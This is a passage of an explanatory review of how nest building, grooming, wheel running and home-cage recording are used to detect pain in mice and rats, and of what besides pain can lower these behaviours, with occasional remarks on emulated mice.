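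Undisturbed mice removed more than 68% of the cotton in the first half hour. Mice injected with sterile water in the abdomen were slower during the first ten minutes but had caught up by 30 minutes. The researchers therefore measured nest building at 30 minutes, which reduced the effect of the injection itself on the results.

Mice then received injections of dilute lactic acid, which irritates the inside of the abdomen, at strengths from 0.1% to 0.32%. Shredding fell as the acid got stronger. The decline was significant at 0.18%, and at 0.32% the mice almost stopped shredding.

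To test whether pain relief would restore shredding, the researchers gave mice the anti-inflammatory drug ketoprofen half an hour before the stronger acid. Doses of 0.1, 0.32 and 1.0 mg per kg of body weight all prevented the decline, but some other doses, including 0.01 mg/kg, did not. Ketoprofen had no significant effect on mice that had received no acid. It also failed to restore shredding in mice given U69,593, a drug that acts on kappa opioid receptors and reduces shredding without any painful injection. Ketoprofen therefore did not simply make mice more eager to shred, so pain relief is the most likely explanation for its effect.

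Morphine gave less consistent results. Garner and colleagues had predicted that it would work, but no dose from 0.1 to 10 mg/kg restored shredding after the 0.32% acid, and the two highest doses reduced shredding on their own. The researchers then tried the weaker acid on a separate group of mice, and 0.1, 0.32 and 1.0 mg/kg all restored shredding. This second result calls for some caution because they designed the experiment after the first had failed, but it fits earlier evidence that opioids work less well against stronger painful stimuli.

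Hanging the cotton from the lid may also have made the test harder to pass, because standing upright to reach it might be especially unpleasant for a mouse with an irritated abdomen. In an earlier study with the same acid and strain, morphine did restore the gathering of cotton from the cage floor. The height of the cotton could matter just as much for a virtual mouse, and moving the clip alone might change its score.

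The acid causes brief pain, and Garner and colleagues did not compare the sexes, so these results do not show how well shredding detects lasting pain or whether it works equally well in males and females.

### Nests in lasting disease

Goldsborough and colleagues studied mice that carry human sickle-cell haemoglobin and develop a painful, lifelong disease like the human one. They tested separate groups aged two, five and ten months, with 13 to 16 mice of both sexes in each. The sick mice gathered nesting cotton about as well as healthy controls at two months, but they did worse at five and ten months.

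The researchers excluded controls that had not nested during a trial period but kept every sickle-cell mouse, because they expected the disease to disrupt nesting. This could exaggerate the difference between the groups, though it probably doesn't explain all of it, since there was no clear difference at two months. A more serious problem is that the sick mice might have gathered less cotton because they were weak or tired. They were anaemic, with damage to several organs, and they had a weaker grip and fell sooner from an upside-down screen. The opioid oxycodone made their paws less sensitive but worsened nesting in both groups.

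Luiz, Peres and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated TRPA1 Blockade Reduces Nociception and Neuroinflammation in a Relapsing–Remitting Mouse Model*, had better evidence against weakness as an explanation for poor nests. They immunised female mice with a fragment of a protein from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, to produce a disease like multiple sclerosis. From day 16, they gave some mice a daily dose of a drug that blocks TRPA1, an ion channel involved in nociception. The four groups, sick or healthy and with or without the drug, had ten mice each. On the evening of day 34, the researchers moved each mouse to its own cage with 2–3 g of cotton and scored the nests the next morning.

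Untreated sick mice built much poorer nests than healthy controls, while sick mice treated with a drug built nests about as good as the controls' nests. The disease did not reduce the distance the mice walked or their ability to stay on a rotating rod, so they seem to have been physically able to build nests. The drug also made their paws less sensitive to touch and cold.

The drug could have improved the nests by relieving pain, but it also lowered several signs of inflammation in the blood and spinal cord, so the treated mice might have built better nests because they felt less ill. Luiz and colleagues say they did not consider nest building a specific measure of nociception. They also tested each mouse only once, so they could not compare its nest with one it had built before the disease. In an emulation, researchers could silence the simulated nociceptors while leaving the inflammatory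 signals to the brain unchanged, which no ordinary anti-inflammatory drug can do. If the nests then improved, pain would be a much stronger explanation for the poor nests than illness.

### What happens after surgery?

Aulehner and colleagues reviewed the use of nest building, burrowing and facial expressions to detect pain after surgery. They searched three databases in March 2020 and found 74 suitable papers. Twenty of these covered nest building in mice, and 14 of the 20 used surgery that opened the abdomen. Ten of the 20 studied only males, seven only females and three both sexes. The sexes were better balanced than in the burrowing research on rats.

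Surgery usually made nests worse. All eight studies that compared mice with their own baseline found an effect, as did seven of the ten that compared operated mice with a separate group. Anaesthesia and handling may also worsen nests, so the baseline comparisons are less convincing than they look. A control group that goes through everything except the operation helps separate these effects from those of the wound.

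Seven studies tested whether painkillers improved nests, and only three found an effect. In the same review, painkillers affected burrowing in five of six mouse studies. Aulehner and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why the drugs often didn't improve nests: they may have left the mice in some pain, nest building may be so sensitive that even slight remaining pain disrupts it, or nests may not be a very informative measure of pain.

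Individual studies in the review bear on these explanations but do not settle the matter. In one, neither 5 nor 50 mg/kg of the anti-inflammatory drug carprofen improved the mice's nests. This counts against the idea that the mice simply needed more of the drug, although a dose as large as 50 mg/kg could have had unwanted effects of its own. One of the three positive studies combined carprofen with the opioid buprenorphine. Its positive result would make sense if a single drug often leaves enough pain to disrupt nest building.

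Aulehner and colleagues decided that the studies differed too much to pool their results statistically. Eleven papers scored the complexity of the nest, five used the time-to-integrate test, three measured how much material the mice had used, two scored how well the mice had gathered it, and two recorded how much of the day the mice spent building. Some papers used more than one measure. The scoring scales included 0–1, 0–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 0–6. Most experimenters supplied cotton squares, but others used hay, wood wool, tissues or strips of paper, and only five papers stated how much material they supplied.

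The standardised mean differences used for burrowing would not have solved the problem, because a judgement of wall height and a yes-or-no result after ten minutes would still not be equivalent. An average of the two would have no clear meaning, and nobody could use it to predict how much a nest score should fall after surgery.

The review has no pooled estimate, only a count of the studies that found an effect. That count is a crude guide, since a small study may miss a real effect and a large one may detect a trivial effect. Only about half of the nest studies described how they kept scorers from knowing the treatment. This matters more for nests than for burrowing, because an experimenter who expects a poor nest can easily judge it to be poor. The review supports the claim that nests get worse after surgery, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much worse they get or how much of the decline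 is due to pain.

### A good nest in the morning

An overnight score shows how good the nest is by morning but not when the mouse built it. Garner and colleagues' healthy mice could tear up most of a cotton square in half an hour, so a mouse that starts several hours late has plenty of time to build an equally good nest by morning.

*Impact of three commonly used blood sampling techniques on the welfare* (Meyer, Kröger and colleagues, 2020) shows that a difference in nest building can disappear quickly. The researchers took blood from male mice by nicking the tail, puncturing a vein in the cheek or inserting a fine tube behind the eye. The last method required a brief anaesthetic, so one control group received only the anaesthetic, and another was only handled. Each group had nine or ten mice. The researchers then replaced each mouse's nest with a fresh cotton square and scored the new nest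 every two hours for ten hours, and again after 24 hours.

Four hours after the procedure, mice sampled from the cheek or behind the eye had poorer nests than those given only the anaesthetic. By 24 hours no groups differed significantly, and most mice scored 4 or 5. Comparing the groups at six times after the procedure raised the chance of a false positive, but the overall difference at four hours had a p-value of 0.003. Multiplying this by six to correct for the repeated comparisons gives 0.018, still below the usual limit of 0.05, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

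Judging by the 24-hour scores alone, the sampling method would have seemed to make no difference to nest building. Meyer and colleagues note that earlier studies found no difference when they scored nests 10 or 24 hours after taking blood. Those studies may have looked too late, so they don't necessarily contradict Meyer and colleagues' result.

The same problem could affect research on painkillers. In *Design and in vivo evaluation of a microparticulate depot formulation of buprenorphine* (2020), the experimenters filmed the mice's faces 3, 5 and 12 hours after surgery but scored their nests only at eight o'clock each morning, so the first score came about 23 hours after surgery. A drug could have helped mice build sooner on the first evening without visibly changing that score.

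A morning score can still detect a longer-lasting problem. Durst and colleagues scored nests 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours after abdominal surgery, and some of their treatment groups still differed at 24 hours. The best time to score depends on how long the mouse is likely to be in pain, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out. Repeated scoring avoids this problem if it does not disturb the mouse. Researchers can also record when building begins. *Histone deacetylase inhibitors VPA and WT161 ameliorate the pathological features* (2024), a study of mice with an Alzheimer's-like disease, describes watching each mouse for two hours to see when it first bit or touched its paper.

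A mouse that starts with a perfect nest can stop building and keep its score for as long as the nest holds together. Meyer and colleagues avoided this by removing the old nest. An emulation restarted from a saved state would need the same precaution, because a nest saved with the mouse would show only that the mouse had once been well enough to build. A simulator could also record every movement of the fibres, which would distinguish a mouse that started late from one that worked slowly all night.

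### Pain or general wellbeing?

Even a well-timed nest score may reflect something other than pain. Durst and colleagues operated on three groups of mice, giving one group local anaesthetics around the wound, another paracetamol in its drinking water, and the third both. A fourth group received general anaesthesia and paracetamol but no operation. Each group had ten males and ten females.

Nest scores do not measure only pain, since the mice without a wound did not build the best nests. Twenty-four hours later, the best nests belonged to the operated mice that had received local anaesthetics without paracetamol. They scored higher than both the unoperated mice and the operated mice that had received both treatments. Paracetamol is an obvious possible cause, since all the other groups had drunk it, but the researchers could not confirm this because they did not test the nests of mice given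 paracetamol alone.

Aulehner and colleagues note that infection, inflammation throughout the body, and models of neurodegenerative and psychiatric disorders can also impair nest building. To build a nest, a mouse must be able to move, be motivated, and organise a series of actions. Many kinds of illness could interfere with this, so nest scores are much more useful for noticing that something is wrong than for identifying the cause. Meyer and colleagues likewise treated nest building as an indicator of welfare and measured facial expressions separately to assess pain.

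Aulehner and colleagues recommend using nests to assess pain only in combination with other measures, and under controlled conditions. Researchers have rarely tested such combinations. Of the 74 papers in the review, five measured both nest building and burrowing, and only one measured both of these and facial expressions. It is therefore still unclear how much a nest score adds to measures of burrowing and facial expression.

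## What do grooming, wheel running and round-the-clock recording add?

A poor nest can show that a mouse is unwell without showing whether it is in pain or where the pain is. Grooming can be more specific, because an animal with a sore paw may lick that paw more and wash the rest of its body less. Running wheels and automatic recording can measure activity all night, when rats and mice are most active, without anyone in the room.

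### Why total grooming time misleads

Rodents spend 30–50% of their waking time grooming, mostly just before and after their daytime sleep. *Unilateral Lesion of Dopamine Neurons Induces Grooming Asymmetry in the Mouse* (2015) describes the usual order. The animal wipes and licks around its nose, then grooms its head, then its flanks, and finally its genitals and tail. Researchers call this four-phase sequence a syntactic chain because it is predictable. Healthy animals groom both sides of the body equally.

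Rodents do not have to learn the grooming sequence. According to *Programmed Grooming after 30 Years of Study* (2024), the brainstem generates it without needing feedback from touch, although the basal ganglia and other forebrain regions modify it. A virtual mouse might therefore groom in the right order even if nobody had simulated its fur, and the grooming would not show that the rest of its brain worked properly.

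Pain can increase the time an animal spends licking or rubbing itself. Sheahan, Copits and colleagues (2015), in *Voluntary Exercise Training*, injected dilute formalin, an irritant, into one hind paw of each mouse. During the next hour, mice that had not exercised spent an average of five to nine minutes licking and lifting that paw, depending on the batch. An observer might have mistaken the licking for extra grooming.

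Studies of head pain also look for an increase in grooming. *Detecting Abnormal Neuronal Activity in a Chronic Migraine Model* (2021) filmed mice for ten minutes and treated extra head grooming as a sign of spontaneous pain. The count included movements on both sides of the head, which are part of normal grooming, so stress could also have raised it. For mice with an injury to the infraorbital nerve, which carries sensation from the middle of the face, *Pretreatment with High Mobility Group Box-1 Monoclonal Antibody Prevents the Onset* (2021) describes a more specific measure, the time they spend rubbing the injured side. Healthy grooming is symmetrical, so a strong preference for one side suggests a problem there.

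The choice of which movements to count as grooming can change a result. Researchers use mice without the *Sapap3* gene to study compulsive behaviour, partly because earlier studies found that these mice spent unusually long grooming. In *The Sapap3−/− mouse reconsidered as a comorbid model* (2023), the researchers counted scratching separately and could not reproduce this finding. When they counted scratching as grooming, they found the difference again.

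Grooming also changes for reasons unrelated to pain. In *M-Track* (2016), the average grooming episode lengthened from about 19 to 41 seconds after researchers picked up mice and coloured their forepaws with fluorescent pens. The effect was gone 20 minutes later. *The translational study of apathy* (2015) cites evidence that repeated defeat by other mice disorganises the order of grooming, and *Sequential super-stereotypy of an instinctive fixed action pattern in hyper-dopaminergic mutant mice* (2005) reports that even normal mice complete the grooming sequence less often in the laboratory than in their home cage.

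A mouse may also groom less just because it is busy. *Striatal ensemble activity in an innate naturalistic behavior* (2023) describes grooming as a low-priority behaviour that fills the time left over from more urgent ones. A mouse that gets a new wheel and runs all night may have less time to groom without being any worse off.

It is more useful to record whole-body grooming and licking of the painful place separately. Alionhart, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Subcutaneous Ketamine on Postlaparotomy Analgesia and Behavior*, did this with 32 female rats after abdominal surgery. An observer who did not know which drugs each rat had received watched ten minutes of video at 30, 90 and 150 minutes after the operation. The observer timed licking of the wound separately from other grooming, even when a rat licked it during a normal wash.

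All the rats received a slow-release painkiller, either the opioid buprenorphine or the anti-inflammatory drug meloxicam, and half also received ketamine. During the first 90 minutes, the rats given ketamine licked their wounds less, showed fewer other signs of pain and were more active. Pain relief would explain all three changes, although ketamine can also stimulate rats directly. But twelve hours after surgery, three of the eight rats given both buprenorphine and ketamine had injured themselves badly enough to reopen their wounds. Counting all licking and grooming together could have made these rats look well.

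### The grooming transfer test

Another way to distinguish washing from wound licking is to mark the animal's head and see how long the mark lasts. Oliver, Thurston and Lofgren (2018) assessed their own version of this, the grooming transfer test, in *Using Cageside Measures to Evaluate Analgesic Efficacy in Mice after Surgery*. The experimenter puts a drop of fluorescent oil between the mouse's ears and checks for it with an ultraviolet torch some hours later. If the mouse has washed its head, the oil will be on its claws and ears, or gone entirely if it washed thoroughly. If it has licked only its belly, the oil will still be between its ears.

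*Subcutaneous and orally self-administered high-dose carprofen shows favorable pharmacokinetic and tolerability profiles* gives the scoring scale:

| Score | Where the oil is visible |
|---|---|
| 1 | Strong where it was applied |
| 2 | Where it was applied and on the claws |
| 3 | Where it was applied and on the ears, sometimes also on the claws |
| 4 | Only a trace where it was applied |
| 5 | Nowhere |

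Oliver and colleagues used the oil and a nest test on male and female mice of two strains at baseline, after anaesthesia and painkillers without surgery, and after abdominal surgery. Mice given both buprenorphine and the anti-inflammatory drug carprofen showed the fewest signs of pain after surgery. Mice given only carprofen or saline showed signs of pain at most of the times tested. Labroots' *Evaluation of Analgesia Efficacy in Postoperative Mice Using Novel Cage-Side Measures* (2018), a conference talk on the same two tests, reports that scores on both changed for 48 hours after surgery, while measures of walking did not change significantly. A mouse that walks normally may therefore still be grooming and nest building less than usual.

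When Alionhart and colleagues tried the test on their rats, those given buprenorphine took longer to remove the oil than those given meloxicam. The buprenorphine group also showed more signs of pain soon after surgery, so poorer pain relief could explain the delay. But buprenorphine might itself slow grooming, and the experiment could not separate the two effects because every rat had surgery.

A painkiller can slow grooming even in animals that have had no surgery. Glasenapp, Bankstahl and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability of prolonged meloxicam treatment in mice seems limited*, gave healthy mice meloxicam in their drinking water for five days. The females became slower to groom off the oil, while the males did not. The drug also damaged the mice's stomachs and intestines, and the researchers had to kill two females whose condition had deteriorated. The slower grooming may have been a sign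 of illness, or even of pain caused by the drug.

### Two experiments with running wheels

Wheel running has the high baseline that a measure of pain-depressed behaviour needs. In Sheahan and colleagues' 2015 experiments, uninjured mice with access to a wheel for 12 hours a night ran an average of 9.9 km. Cobos and Portillo-Salido report that inflammation in both hind paws greatly reduced running and that several painkillers restored it. Caffeine did not, so stimulating an injured mouse does not seem to be enough to make it run.

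Two research groups reached different conclusions about mice with only one inflamed paw. In *Inflammation and nerve injury minimally affect mouse voluntary behaviors*, Sheahan, Siuda and colleagues (2017) gave mice a wheel for two hours in the middle of the day. The mice first spent two hours a day for two days in a cage with a locked wheel to get used to it. The researchers then unlocked the wheel for a baseline session and excluded the 10% of mice that ran less than 200 m.

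In *Voluntary and evoked behavioral correlates in inflammatory pain conditions*, Pitzer, Kuner and Tappe-Theodor (2016) left the wheel in the cage all the time. They recorded one day of running, injected one hind paw with adjuvant or saline, and recorded for another ten days without disturbing the mice.

| | Sheahan and colleagues (2017) | Pitzer and colleagues (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | Male C57BL/6J, 11–23 per group | Male C57BL/6N, 6 per group |
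| Access to the wheel | 11 am to 1 pm, every other day after injection | Day and night |
| One inflamed paw | No effect | Less running for 2–3 days |
| Two inflamed paws | Less running on day 1, full recovery by day 7 | Not tested |
| Paws sensitive to touch | Until day 9 | Throughout the 9 days of testing |

Time of day may explain why the studies disagree about how one inflamed paw affects running. Pitzer and colleagues' mice ran mainly between 9 pm and 4 am and hardly at all in daylight, so a midday session measures running when a mouse with its own wheel would normally be resting. Session length may also matter, since a mouse with one sore paw might manage two hours but not a whole night. The experiments differed in time of day, session length and substrain of mouse, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Sheahan and colleagues also did not publish the distances for mice with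 one inflamed paw, so those mice may have run normally or slightly less than normal.

Pitzer and colleagues' baseline can understate the effect of pain on running. Their healthy mice kept increasing their running until about the sixth day, probably because they were still getting used to the wheel. A mouse in pain on the fifth day might therefore match its first-day distance while running much less than it would have if healthy. Comparison with the saline group shows this shortfall, but that group also ran less on the day after the injection, so a needle in the paw or the handling involved can reduce running even without lasting inflammation.

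In both experiments, running recovered while inflamed paws were still sensitive. Pitzer and colleagues suggest that spontaneous pain lasts only a few days after the injection. They cite evidence that rodents spontaneously lift an inflamed paw for only a day or two, and that they prefer places associated with pain relief only early on. If they are right, a mouse that is running normally again may still have a tender paw but little pain when nobody touches it.

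Alternatively, the mice may have learned to run without putting much weight on the sore paw. Pitzer and colleagues found evidence against this, since group-housed mice with one inflamed paw were walking normally again by the sixth day. But they tested walking, running and paw sensitivity in separate groups of mice, so they could not check whether any one mouse ran normally on a paw that was still sensitive.

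Sheahan and colleagues measured both paw sensitivity and the loss of running in 12 mice, and found no significant correlation between them. With so few animals, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Painkillers complicate the use of wheel running as a sign of pain, as they do with grooming. In Glasenapp and colleagues' healthy mice, meloxicam reduced the time spent running at night by 47% in males and 42% in females on the third day, though the mice ran as fast as before. If an injured mouse given the same treatment did not resume running, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the injury still hurt.

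### Does nerve injury reduce running?

In 2017, Sheahan and colleagues also tested mice with the sciatic nerve injury that had reduced burrowing in Shepherd and colleagues' experiments. From day 5 to day 41 after surgery, these mice ran as far as mice given a sham operation, although their paws were much more sensitive to touch. The sessions again took place in the middle of the day.

The group's 2015 study had used the same injury but let mice run at night, for either two or 12 hours. Sheahan and colleagues concluded that injured and uninjured mice ran equivalent distances, because none of the differences was statistically significant. But the average distances were not the same:

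| Access to the wheel | Uninjured mice | Injured mice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a night, first week | 7.3 km | 5.3 km | −27% |
| 2 hours a night, second week | 10.6 km | 8.8 km | −17% |
| 12 hours a night, first week | 35.6 km | 24.8 km | −30% |
| 12 hours a night, second week | 64.5 km | 50.4 km | −22% |

The injured mice ran less in every comparison. The 12-hour groups had only six to eight mice each, so the experiment could have missed a real fall of 20–30%. The 2017 paper also cites conflicting results. In a different experiment by Pitzer's group, the same injury reduced running in the home cage, but only at night. In a study by Grace and colleagues, rats with a constricted nerve ran as far as controls. We can therefore be less sure that the nerve injury that reduces burrowing leaves running unchanged.

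Even a clear reduction might not be due to pain, because the operation cuts nerve fibres that control muscles as well as those that carry sensation. In the 2015 study, the injured mice's calf muscles wasted and the mice fell sooner from an upside-down screen. In 2017, Sheahan and colleagues gave injured mice an experimental painkiller that made their paws less sensitive, but the mice did not put more weight on the injured leg. The researchers concluded that the abnormal walking was probably due to weakness. In an emulation, researchers could distinguish pain from weakness by cutting only the simulated sensory fibres, leaving the muscles under normal control.

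### Can running relieve pain?

Wheel running may also reduce the pain it is meant to detect. *Voluntary wheel exercise reduces pain behavior by modulating neuroinflammation in neuropathic pain* (Zhu, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments in which rodents with nerve damage became less sensitive after voluntary running. In two rat studies, six weeks of running before a nerve injury reduced later sensitivity, while less than three weeks seemed too short. Among mice with nerve damage from an antiretroviral drug, those that ran were less sensitive than sedentary mice only from the ninth week.

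In 2015, Sheahan and colleagues found no such benefit from running. They compared mice that had a working wheel with mice that had a locked one, so both groups had the same cage and spent the same time alone. After two weeks of running for 12 hours a night, mice injected with formalin licked and lifted the paw for an average of 223 seconds between 11 and 60 minutes after the injection, compared with 224 seconds for mice with locked wheels. Two weeks of running also did not make the paw less sensitive in nerve-injured mice, which started running eight to ten days after surgery. Zhu and colleagues leave this study out of their table of experiments, so the benefits of running look more consistent there than they are.

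Two weeks may have been too short, or the mice may have started too late. Late exercise can still help, though. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment in which running partly relieved sensitivity that the cancer drug paclitaxel had already caused. They also cite two studies in which nerve-injured mice that ran further took longer to pull their paws away from heat. More running may have given more relief, or mice in less pain may have chosen to run more.

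In 2017, Sheahan and colleagues left a day between running sessions in case running relieved pain. Pitzer and colleagues let their mice run every night and didn't test the runners' paws, so they can't rule out that running itself sped up recovery. With an emulation, researchers could start two copies of an injured mouse from one saved state, give one a working wheel and the other a locked wheel, and later compare their responses to the same virtual filament. But an emulation of neurons alone might not reproduce any pain relief. Zhu and colleagues attribute the relief largely to fewer inflammatory signals and less activity in glial cells, the non-neuronal cells that support and protect the nervous system.

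### Recording the home cage day and night

A wheel has to be put in the cage and measures only running, while other systems record whatever the animal does there. Pitzer and colleagues put the home cage on a carbon-fibre plate that picks up vibrations. Climbing, grooming, rearing and walking each shake the cage in a characteristic way, so software can identify each behaviour from its vibrations and count how often it occurs or add up how long it lasts.

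Camera systems find the animal in each video frame and calculate how far it has moved since the previous frame. People usually label the behaviours in a sample of video by hand, and a machine-learning program learns which movements go with each label. The program then labels the remaining video, and researchers compare some of its labels with a person's. M-Track instead uses the colours on a mouse's forepaws to follow each stroke as the animal grooms.

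Pitzer and colleagues recorded mice on the vibration plate for one day before and three days after inflaming one hind paw. Among mice that had lived in groups before the recording, those with an inflamed paw moved and climbed less than controls and spent more time motionless. The differences were larger at night. In mice that had already been living alone, the pattern was similar but weaker, and the reduction in distance was not significant. These groups had only six mice each.

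The controls became less active too, because the baseline was measured on the first day, when all the mice were exploring an unfamiliar cage and were more active than normal. An uninjured virtual mouse might show the same decline within a day of being placed in a new habitat, so researchers would need to let it settle before measuring a baseline.

Other recordings of movement after inflammation gave conflicting results. Pitzer and colleagues discuss an earlier study that used a different recording system and found no change in the distance mice moved. It also used two injections of half as much adjuvant, a week apart, so the dose and the recording system could both have affected the result. Cobos and Portillo-Salido describe a clearer result from animals tracked with radio transmitters. Animals with both hind paws inflamed moved markedly less in the home cage, and the anti-inflammatory drug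 indomethacin reduced this deficit.

Surgery can also reduce movement even when animals receive the usual painkillers. In *Refining pain management in mice by comparing multimodal analgesia and NSAID monotherapy* (2024), researchers opened the skulls of mice and tracked their movements in the home cage. All the operated groups moved less than untouched mice for the first 20 hours, whichever painkillers they had received. Anaesthesia and painkillers without surgery did not reduce movement, so the operation itself must have done so. Distance alone cannot show whether the mice were still in pain or were less active because of the head injury.

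Detailed labels such as "licking the wound" would be more informative than distance, but small error rates can badly distort the total for a rare behaviour. Suppose a mouse licks its wound for ten minutes a day, and a program correctly labels 90% of that time but also mislabels 1% of the rest of the day as wound licking. It will record nine real minutes and about 14 false ones, even though its overall accuracy is nearly 99%. If the licking then doubles to 20 minutes a day, the recorded total will rise by less than 40%. A home-cage study therefore needs to report the error rate for each behaviour, not just overall accuracy.

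Missing video can also bias a result. *Enhanced facial grimacing when laparotomy involves cutaneous and visceral tissue injury* (2025) describes PainFace, a program that looks for signs of pain in the faces of mice. PainFace examined one frame per second from 30-minute videos, or 1,800 frames per video. The researchers used only frames in which it could find all the facial features it needed, and only videos with at least 225 such frames. This avoids scoring faces the camera cannot see properly. But if mice in severe pain curl up or turn away more often, the rule could exclude some of them.

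A simulator would avoid missing frames and tracking errors because it would have the exact position of every limb. Researchers would still have to decide which movements counted as washing and which as licking a wound, and a tongue passing over an injured belly during a normal wash could count as either.

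## What besides pain lowers these behaviours?

A mouse that stops digging may be in pain, but it may also be ill, weak, drowsy, frightened, brain-damaged or uninterested. Even a perfect record of its movements would not by itself show which. If a painkiller restores the digging, that does not always show that pain was the cause, because painkillers have other effects.

### Illness without an injury

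An infection can stop an unwounded animal from burrowing. In *The effect of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory agents on behavioural changes and cytokine production* (2010), Teeling, Cunningham and colleagues imitated an infection by injecting female mice with lipopolysaccharide (LPS), a piece of bacterial cell wall that provokes an immune response. Over the next few hours the mice burrowed far less, moved less in an open box and became colder. The same group had earlier found that a hundredth of this dose markedly reduced burrowing without causing a fever.

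Indomethacin and ibuprofen, given half an hour to an hour before the LPS, prevented much of the decline. Both are anti-inflammatory painkillers that block the production of prostaglandins, which make nociceptors more sensitive and also help to bring on the general symptoms of illness. The mice may have burrowed more because they felt less ill, but a researcher who didn't know about the LPS might have concluded that they had been in pain.

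LPS may also hurt, since pain researchers sometimes inject it to cause painful inflammation. Paracetamol did not restore burrowing, which is some evidence that pain was not the main cause of the decline, though the mice might have needed a stronger painkiller.

### Weak or drowsy animals

Wheel running depends on working muscles. *Early Detection of Motor Dysfunction in the SOD1G93A Mouse Model* uses it to find movement problems in mice with a disease like amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

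Weakness is harder to separate from pain when one injury causes both. In *Additive Effects of Environmental Enrichment and Ketamine on Neuropathic Pain Relief*, the researchers expected rats with spinal cord injuries to burrow less because of both pain and impaired movement.

Posture sometimes helps to distinguish pain from weakness. A rodent with an inflamed paw shifts its weight onto the other leg, and Cobos and Portillo-Salido report that standard painkillers reduce this. But after a nerve injury, morphine, gabapentin and a local anaesthetic cream did little or nothing to change how the animals stood, probably because the surgery had also weakened the leg. An animal with a weakened leg might still dig badly after its pain had gone.

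Sedation can also hide pain relief. In animals with nerve injuries, 30 mg/kg of gabapentin restored normal burrowing. A dose of 100 mg/kg did not, but it also made the animals very drowsy and reduced burrowing even after a sham operation.

Some drugs disrupt nest building without making a mouse drowsy. In *Triazole 187 is a biased KOR agonist that suppresses itch without sedation*, Volf, Brust and colleagues (2026) gave healthy male mice U50,488H, a drug that activates kappa opioid receptors. They then ran the test in which mice gather cotton from six zones of a cage. The mice gathered less cotton at 1 mg/kg, but walked significantly less only above 3 mg/kg. Triazole 187, a newer drug for the same receptor, also disrupted nesting at higher doses, but did not significantly reduce the distance male mice walked at any dose.

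A researcher who checks for sedation by watching mice walk could therefore miss a drug's effect on nests. A poor nest also would not show that the drug felt unpleasant. Volf and colleagues note that both drugs with pleasant effects in people and drugs with unpleasant ones disrupt nesting. Their examples include cannabis, alcohol, morphine and antidepressants.

### Frightened animals

*The olfactory hole-board test in rats* describes how cat odour or fox urine makes rodents hide, move around less and stop foraging. Milder conditions can have a similar effect. Shepherd and colleagues found that healthy mice burrowed less when the tube was transparent and the room was lit.

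Handling is a particular problem because it can affect both the behaviour and the pain. Dodds and colleagues warn that it can stop rodents exploring and temporarily dull pain, an effect called stress-induced analgesia. A mouse just picked up by the tail might therefore be less active even though it is in less pain.

### Brain damage and loss of motivation

Damage to the hippocampus can reduce several of these behaviours at once. In *Hippocampal cytotoxic lesion effects on species-typical behaviours in mice*, mice with such damage burrowed less and completely stopped hoarding food from outside their home base. They also build poorer nests. According to *Multiple Behavior Phenotypes of the Fragile-X Syndrome Mouse Model*, most mice of a common laboratory strain score 4 or 5 on the five-point nest scale, but the median after hippocampal damage is around 1 or 2.

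An animal may also be physically able to dig and nest but have little interest in doing so. Baumann, Moreira and colleagues (2016), in *Preliminary Evidence of Apathetic-Like Behavior*, studied year-old male mice with only about 5% of the normal amount of VMAT2, a protein that neurons need to store dopamine and related chemicals. The median of these mice tore up 51% of its nesting cotton, compared with 91% for normal mice. These mice also had a weaker preference for sweetened water. They did as well as normal mice in a swimming test for signs of depression, so Baumann and colleagues suggest they were apathetic rather than depressed.

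The evidence that these mice burrowed less is weak. The two groups did not differ significantly overall. After looking at the data, the researchers split each group into good and poor burrowers, and only one of six comparisons was significant, the one for overnight burrowing by the poor burrowers. If the six comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

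### Comparing four groups

The standard argument that an animal is in pain is that an injury reduces the behaviour and a painkiller restores it at a dose that does not increase it in healthy animals. Testing this takes four groups, with healthy and injured animals each given either the drug or a placebo. The table uses invented numbers to show how many grams of material an average animal in each group might dig out in tests of three drugs.

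| Drug (invented figures) | Healthy, placebo | Healthy, drug | Injured, placebo | Injured, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 100 g | 100 g | 40 g | 85 g |
| Stimulant | 100 g | 145 g | 40 g | 85 g |
| Sedating painkiller | 100 g | 60 g | 40 g | 45 g |

To find out whether a drug does something extra for injured animals, researchers subtract its effect in healthy ones:

extra effect = (injured with drug − injured with placebo) − (healthy with drug − healthy with placebo)

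Subtracting the healthy animals' change from the injured animals' change gives (85 − 40) − (100 − 100) = 45 g for the painkiller and (85 − 40) − (145 − 100) = 0 g for the stimulant. The injured animals improved by 45 g with either drug, so only the results from healthy animals distinguish the two.

The sedating painkiller raised burrowing in injured animals by only 5 g, from 40 g to 45 g, but this understates its pain relief because the drug also lowered burrowing in healthy animals by 40 g, from 100 g to 60 g. If sedation lowers burrowing by the same 40 g in injured animals, pain relief added 45 g (5 + 40), the same as for the ordinary painkiller. If sedation instead lowers burrowing by 40%, the injured animals would have burrowed 75 g without the sedation (45 / 0.6), and pain relief added only 35 g. It is safer to find a dose that does not affect healthy animals than to try to subtract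 the effect of sedation afterwards.

In *A Selective Adenylyl Cyclase 1 Inhibitor Relieves Pain Without Causing Tolerance*, Giacoletti, Price and colleagues (2022) tested how two drugs affected nest building in male mice. An injection of lactic acid into the abdomen greatly reduced nest building. Morphine restored it at 0.3 and 1 mg/kg but not at 3 mg/kg, a dose that also disrupted nest building in healthy mice.

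The other drug, ST034307, blocks an enzyme involved in pain signalling. It partly restored nest building at 3, 10 and 30 mg/kg, and no dose tested disrupted nest building in healthy mice. It also reduced writhing after an injection of acid, except in mice bred without the enzyme. The researchers could not detect the drug in the brain, so it probably did not work by making the mice more eager to build.

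Some experiments don't test the drug in healthy animals. In *Synergistic interaction between trazodone and gabapentin in rodent models of neuropathic pain*, nerve-injured rats burrowed an average of 701 g, compared with 1,340 g for healthy rats. Low doses of trazodone and gabapentin reversed the deficit when given together but not separately. The healthy rats in this comparison received only a placebo, so the combination might have made any rat burrow more.

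### When the four-group test misleads

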